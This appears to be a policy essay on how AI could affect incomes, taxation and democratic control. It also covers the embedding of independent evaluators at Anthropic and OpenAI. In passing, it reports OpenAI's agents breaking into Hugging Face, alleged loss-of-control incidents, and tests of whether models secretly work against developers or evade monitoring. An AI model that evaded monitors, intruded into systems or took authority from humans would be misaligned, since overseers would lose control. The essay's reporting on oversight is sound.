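The advice against taxing AI early may have an exception. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, which could happen soon, according to the paper. Governments would still have to decide what to tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who consider taxes on robots and automation hard to define and administer. An accounting program that suggests entries, for example, may replace one clerk and help another.

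### Sharing ownership

A public wealth fund that owned a tenth of the capital in the opening example could pay each of the 100 people 0.94 a year, more than the average wage of 0.6. Korinek and Lockwood recommend building up such stakes early as insurance, because the shares pay out if AI makes labour worthless and people still have their wages if AI disappoints. Voluntary "windfall clauses", in which companies promise to share exceptional profits, could serve the same purpose if the companies keep their promise.

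The fund could buy shares with tax revenue, but investors who expect an AI boom will already have bid up the price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz to tax generative AI companies in shares instead of cash, which would make the public a part-owner. The fund also needs to reinvest, because if it paid out everything it earned while private owners doubled their capital, a 10% stake would fall to 5.3%.

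With universal shares, which Korinek and Lockwood call "Universal Basic Capital", people own the capital themselves, so their income doesn't depend on a yearly government vote. But some could sell their shares and have nothing left to live on. Trammell and Patel suggest that, without other redistribution, a limit on how fast people may spend their assets could become necessary.

A compute allowance would let each person use a certain amount of compute or rent it out. Most people would probably rent out much of theirs, so the allowance would be a basic income whose value depends on the price of compute. Building more data centres doesn't raise that price in Restrepo's model, so a fixed allowance would become a smaller share of income as compute grew. Setting the allowance as a percentage of all compute would prevent this.

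### Paying everyone or only those who work

Growth makes a basic income more affordable. Giving each of the 100 people 0.6 a year costs 60% of output when output is 100, and 6% when it is 1,000. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income ends up going to the owners of capital. A basic income, like a low wage, would buy less if food and housing became scarce. Korinek warns in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that food and housing may become more expensive relative to computers and robots.

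Wage subsidies keep people in work, but at a growing cost. If an agent can do an accountant's work for $2 an hour, raising her pay to $40 costs the government $38 an hour, or $76,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The government could instead give her the $76,000 without conditions, and she could still choose to earn the $4,000 that her year's work is worth. The subsidy also gives nothing to people who can't work.

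Korinek and Megan Juelfs, in research that Korinek and Lockwood cite, find that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't take into account. People who enjoy working can do it for very little pay. Korinek told Sablik that someone who finds meaning in a job might keep it for a penny a day, much as retired people volunteer now. But a worker's colleagues may depend on her for company, and people may underestimate how much they need the structure a job gives their day. A subsidy could be worthwhile for either reason, though clubs or voluntary work might provide the same benefits for less.

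### Proposals in the US Senate

Politicians have started to propose ways of sharing the income from AI. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank critical of such taxes, Senator Mark Kelly wants an "AI Horizon Fund" that the AI industry would pay for. In his plan, he lists taxes on the industry's profits or revenues among the options but doesn't choose between them. The choice matters because a company making losses would pay a tax on revenue but not on profits.

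Senator Bernie Sanders proposes an excise tax on technology that automates work. He would also end the full deduction for equipment, which lets a firm subtract a machine's whole cost from its taxable profit. With that deduction and a 30% tax, the government in effect pays $30 of the cost of a $100 machine. If the machine returns $105 a year later, the government takes $31.50 and the firm gets $73.50 on the $70 it put in, still a 5% return. Korinek and Lockwood note that a profit tax with this deduction falls only on rents, or returns above the normal level, if firms can't also deduct interest. Ending the deduction would make ordinary investment less attractive too. Sanders relies on the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that the tax code already favours automation, so that may be part of his purpose.

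### Countries with little compute

A national tax or fund can share only the income that the country can collect. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and know-how made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once machines can produce without workers. Income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country starts with, so a country with a twentieth as much capital per person as another would have about a twentieth of the income per person.

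Natural resources would help some poor countries. Companies are building data centres in the Gulf states for their oil rather than their workers. But only about 5% of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, they wouldn't become rich for a long time. Foreigners also own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

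Suppose a country's call centres earn $10 billion a year from foreign clients, and AI companies abroad then offer to do the work for $1 billion. The clients save $9 billion and the AI companies receive $1 billion, but the call centre workers' government can't tax either group. Korinek warns that while governments can compensate people who lose out within a country, there is no effective way to compensate a whole country whose exports lose their value.

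Taxing capital at home may not help such a country much, because investors can invest elsewhere, and faster growth makes that easier. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she then puts all her new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there as in the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or less than a year at a 100% return. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise concludes that capital taxes will often require international cooperation.

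A country with savings can buy shares in foreign AI companies, but the poorest countries have little to invest. They could more easily tax the AI services their residents buy, wherever the seller is based. But the residents would pay most of that tax, so it would mainly move income around within the country and bring in little from the owners abroad.

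## Who controls the machines and the overseers

Taxes and public shareholdings can give people an income from machines without giving them any say in what the machines do. Most jobs in oversight wouldn't give them a say either, but voters who have never done such work can help elect a government that restricts the machines. The number of people a country employs to check the machines' work need not determine whether a few company directors or its parliament sets the machines' goals.

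### Why institutions might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in six steps that people could lose control of society even if no AI system rebels.

1. The economy, culture and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep it that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because companies and governments can't function without human work.
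3. Once machines can do that work, companies and governments need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, for example by selling addictive media, AI makes them better at it.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can lobby for laws that let it replace more.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or change what happens, and they may not even be able to feed themselves.

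How much influence people keep depends largely on how much of it comes from being needed. Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, so they gain when citizens are educated and productive. They also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, machines do the policing, and software drafts and interprets the laws, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens.

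Competition from machines could weaken a government's financial incentive to pay for schools. Suppose a pupil's education costs the government $120,000 and raises her earnings by $20,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $240,000 over a 40-year career, twice what it spent. But if that competition holds her wage at $2 an hour, or $4,000 a year, she will pay at most $48,000 in tax over her career, however good the school was. The government may still pay for her education, but it will need a reason other than tax revenue.

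Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people lose influence even as investments or a basic income raise their living standards. They warn that redistribution could even speed up that loss. Citizens have bargaining power when the government depends on their taxes, and they lose most of it when they depend on government payments instead.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because the competition that leads firms to drop human review also pushes governments to automate. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

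### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful with votes or revolt. Governments that live on oil or minerals depend much less on their citizens' work for revenue, and many of them neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect in many more countries, and a stronger one, because oil runs out and still needs people to manage it.

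Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If company taxes elsewhere came to provide shares as large as oil does in these two countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

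They also argue that although parents may well always want human teachers, a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to fund the schools that employ them.

But their own evidence is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think such rulers spend on their people according to the threats they see to their own power.

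If that is right, fear of revolt can protect people whose work the ruler doesn't need. But it would protect them less if AI let the police predict unrest and stop it early, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Citizens would therefore be worst off under a government that needs neither their taxes nor their consent.

### Norway, pensioners and AI representatives

Many people doubt that the resource curse is a general law. *Resource Curse Revisited* (Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy, 2015) reports that critics point to Botswana, Chile and Malaysia, which escaped it, and object that some of the research uses small samples. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong thinks that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be useful.

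Norway already had long-standing democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, as heltaher points out in an essay on how countries escape the resource curse. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have courts and elections in place when the new wealth from machines arrived. But Norway is only a partial test, because no democracy, Norway included, has yet had a government that needed almost nothing from its citizens. About 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries.

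Pensioners are better evidence that votes can protect people who don't work. Governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes, could strike and expect to draw a pension one day. Their example shows that workers will support a minority who don't work, but it doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered.

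Elections could also continue but have less effect on policy. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Voters could still remove those politicians, but their replacements might ask the same systems and get the same advice.

Property rights may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs despite their strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Drago and Laine instead expect today's rich to keep a permanent advantage, because money will buy superhuman labour in any field. The two predictions differ on which owners would benefit, but people who own nothing would gain little under either.

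Kulveit and colleagues themselves make a more hopeful suggestion, which is to develop AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with the pace of machine decisions. A delegate could make a tenant's vote count for more by reading a 2,000-page bill overnight and telling her which clause raises her rent.

An AI delegate wouldn't give her anything to bargain with, though. A union with a brilliant AI negotiator still can't threaten a strike if the employer can run the factory without its members. She would also have to trust whoever built the delegate, and its work might be as hard for her to check as an AI agent's work is for an accountant. AI delegates therefore look more useful for defending rights people still have than for winning back rights they have lost.

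### Who can silence or dismiss an overseer

Overseers who depend on the company they oversee may hesitate to criticise it. In October 2026 Anthropic tried to reduce that problem by giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, office space and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams have. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can insist only on narrow redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

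If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic wants such evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues.

METR has its own funding, and reports in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But for much of its work, it needs AI companies to give it access to their models. Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker terms than it gives METR. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, needs the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

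OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

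These terms are much stricter. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams, and it can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

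Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

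The engineer may also keep quiet. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work, and thezvi thinks this could discourage others from talking. He welcomes the assessments but notes that none will cover whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. In the United States, those examiners work for public bodies such as the Federal Reserve.

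| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | American bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | A public regulator |
| What they can publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions | Very little, since examination reports are confidential |
| What they can do about a danger | Warn the company and the public | Warn the company and the public | Report to a regulator that can order changes |
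| Can the company replace them? | It can choose another evaluator | It can choose another assessor after four months | No |

METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but it can't make Anthropic do anything. Whether a company can stop paying its overseer matters more than whether it pays at all. Many American banks must pay fees for their own supervision, and they can't withhold the money if they dislike a report.

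The number of overseers matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit had a similar difficulty when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

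Even brief access can still be useful, because a small team can discover that a safeguard fails without being able to establish that the company is safe. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models and found several new weaknesses.

### The dispute of November 2026

These arrangements assume that people should stay in control. On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to disagree. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, they think people will, and should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said Amodei had consistently supported human supervision.

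Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he writes that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He doubts that autocrats make better decisions, but argues that even if they did, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for those decisions. He distinguishes handing government over to AI from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug.

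He had sounded less cautious before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he spoke of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead and give people orders. Neither remark proves that he wants AI to govern, since a safety-critical case could be a single car journey and the 2024 remark was a prediction rather than a wish.

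Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Meta and OpenAI both compete with Anthropic, and Axios reported that competitors privately worry that talk of ceding control increases political opposition.

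In these remarks, all three men oppose government by AI, but keeping people in charge could mean leaving control with voters or with three chief executives. Amodei is the most specific, calling for democratic control and warning that AI companies might usurp power. His distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern may be hard to maintain, though. Drafting a tax rule, forecasting a budget and ranking a list of asylum claims are all tasks, but a minister who delegates thousands of them to AI may have few decisions left to make. Kulveit and colleagues describe this slow loss of control.

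### How the public could share control

Public regulators could have the independence that METR and Apollo lack. If the law allows, a regulator can enter a company without an invitation and order it to stop. But regulators still need staff who understand the systems, and the companies can pay those people more.

American states already have some of this power. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), state attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI when it restructured, and the company's nonprofit parent kept control over safety decisions. Those decisions include how to test a model of unknown ability and how soon to resume training after an incident. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but it usually starts after the harm is done.

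Elected bodies can decide what the machines are for, which a regulator usually can't. A parliament could reserve some compute for medical research or ban AI from deciding asylum claims. But parliaments are slow, and a national one can't bind companies abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrict AI, the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least power. They want faster and more representative democratic processes, but doubt that letting citizens vote on everything would help if AI-generated media were shaping what citizens want.

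Workers can influence a company from inside, through board seats and strikes. In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. At companies with between 500 and 2,000 workers, they elect a third. A company that used automation to shrink from 10,000 employees to 1,000 would therefore owe its workers a third of the seats instead of half, and at 400 employees it would generally owe them none. Strikes lose force even sooner because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, unions have less leverage when the employer can use AI instead. Worker representation works best while companies still need many people, and it would last longer if laws tied board seats to something other than headcount.

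Shares can carry votes as well as income, so a public wealth fund could also give citizens some control, depending on the voting rules. Suppose each share in an AI company has one vote, except the founders' shares, which have ten. If the fund owns 10% of the company and the founders own 15%, the founders have 64% of the votes and the fund has 4%, although it receives a tenth of the dividends. The fund would gain more control from a right to veto specific decisions, such as releasing a model that has failed its safety tests, than from buying another 10%.

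Somebody also has to cast the fund's votes. If a minister casts them, the fund gives more power to a government that may already need its citizens less. If citizens elect the fund's trustees, they gain another way to be heard, provided they pay attention to how the trustees vote.

These arrangements fail under different conditions. Strikes work only while companies need workers. Regulators, parliaments and shares depend on laws that a government might change, but they can survive the end of most human work. Such laws are easier to obtain while governments and companies still need people.

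### A few powerful overseers

Giving overseers more authority makes them better safeguards but also more dangerous, because people who can stop or redirect the machines that run a country's banks, hospitals and police could use that power for their own benefit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports placing evaluators inside AI companies but warns that a few companies must not control oversight, according to The Indian Express's *The AI safety debate*.

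Large organisations are better protected against illegal orders than small groups because more people have the chance to refuse. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the order. If the order needs 100 people, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6%. If it needs only ten overseers, the chance is about 60%. In practice, people tend to follow their colleagues, so large groups offer less protection than this calculation suggests, but still more than small ones. An army of machines under ten overseers would have far fewer people who could refuse.

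Concentrating oversight in a few organizations also increases the risk from honest overseers. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could go unnoticed at both. An evaluator with employee-level access to several companies would also be an attractive target for attackers. In 2026 someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

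One protection is to make stopping a machine easier than redirecting it. Any one of several independent overseers could pause a system for a day, while changing its goals would need the agreement of many people who answer to different institutions. Even a pause can be a threat if a hospital depends on the system, so a court or an elected body would have to confirm it quickly. That body also needs a way to dismiss an overseer who abuses the power, without letting the company dismiss overseers for using it properly.
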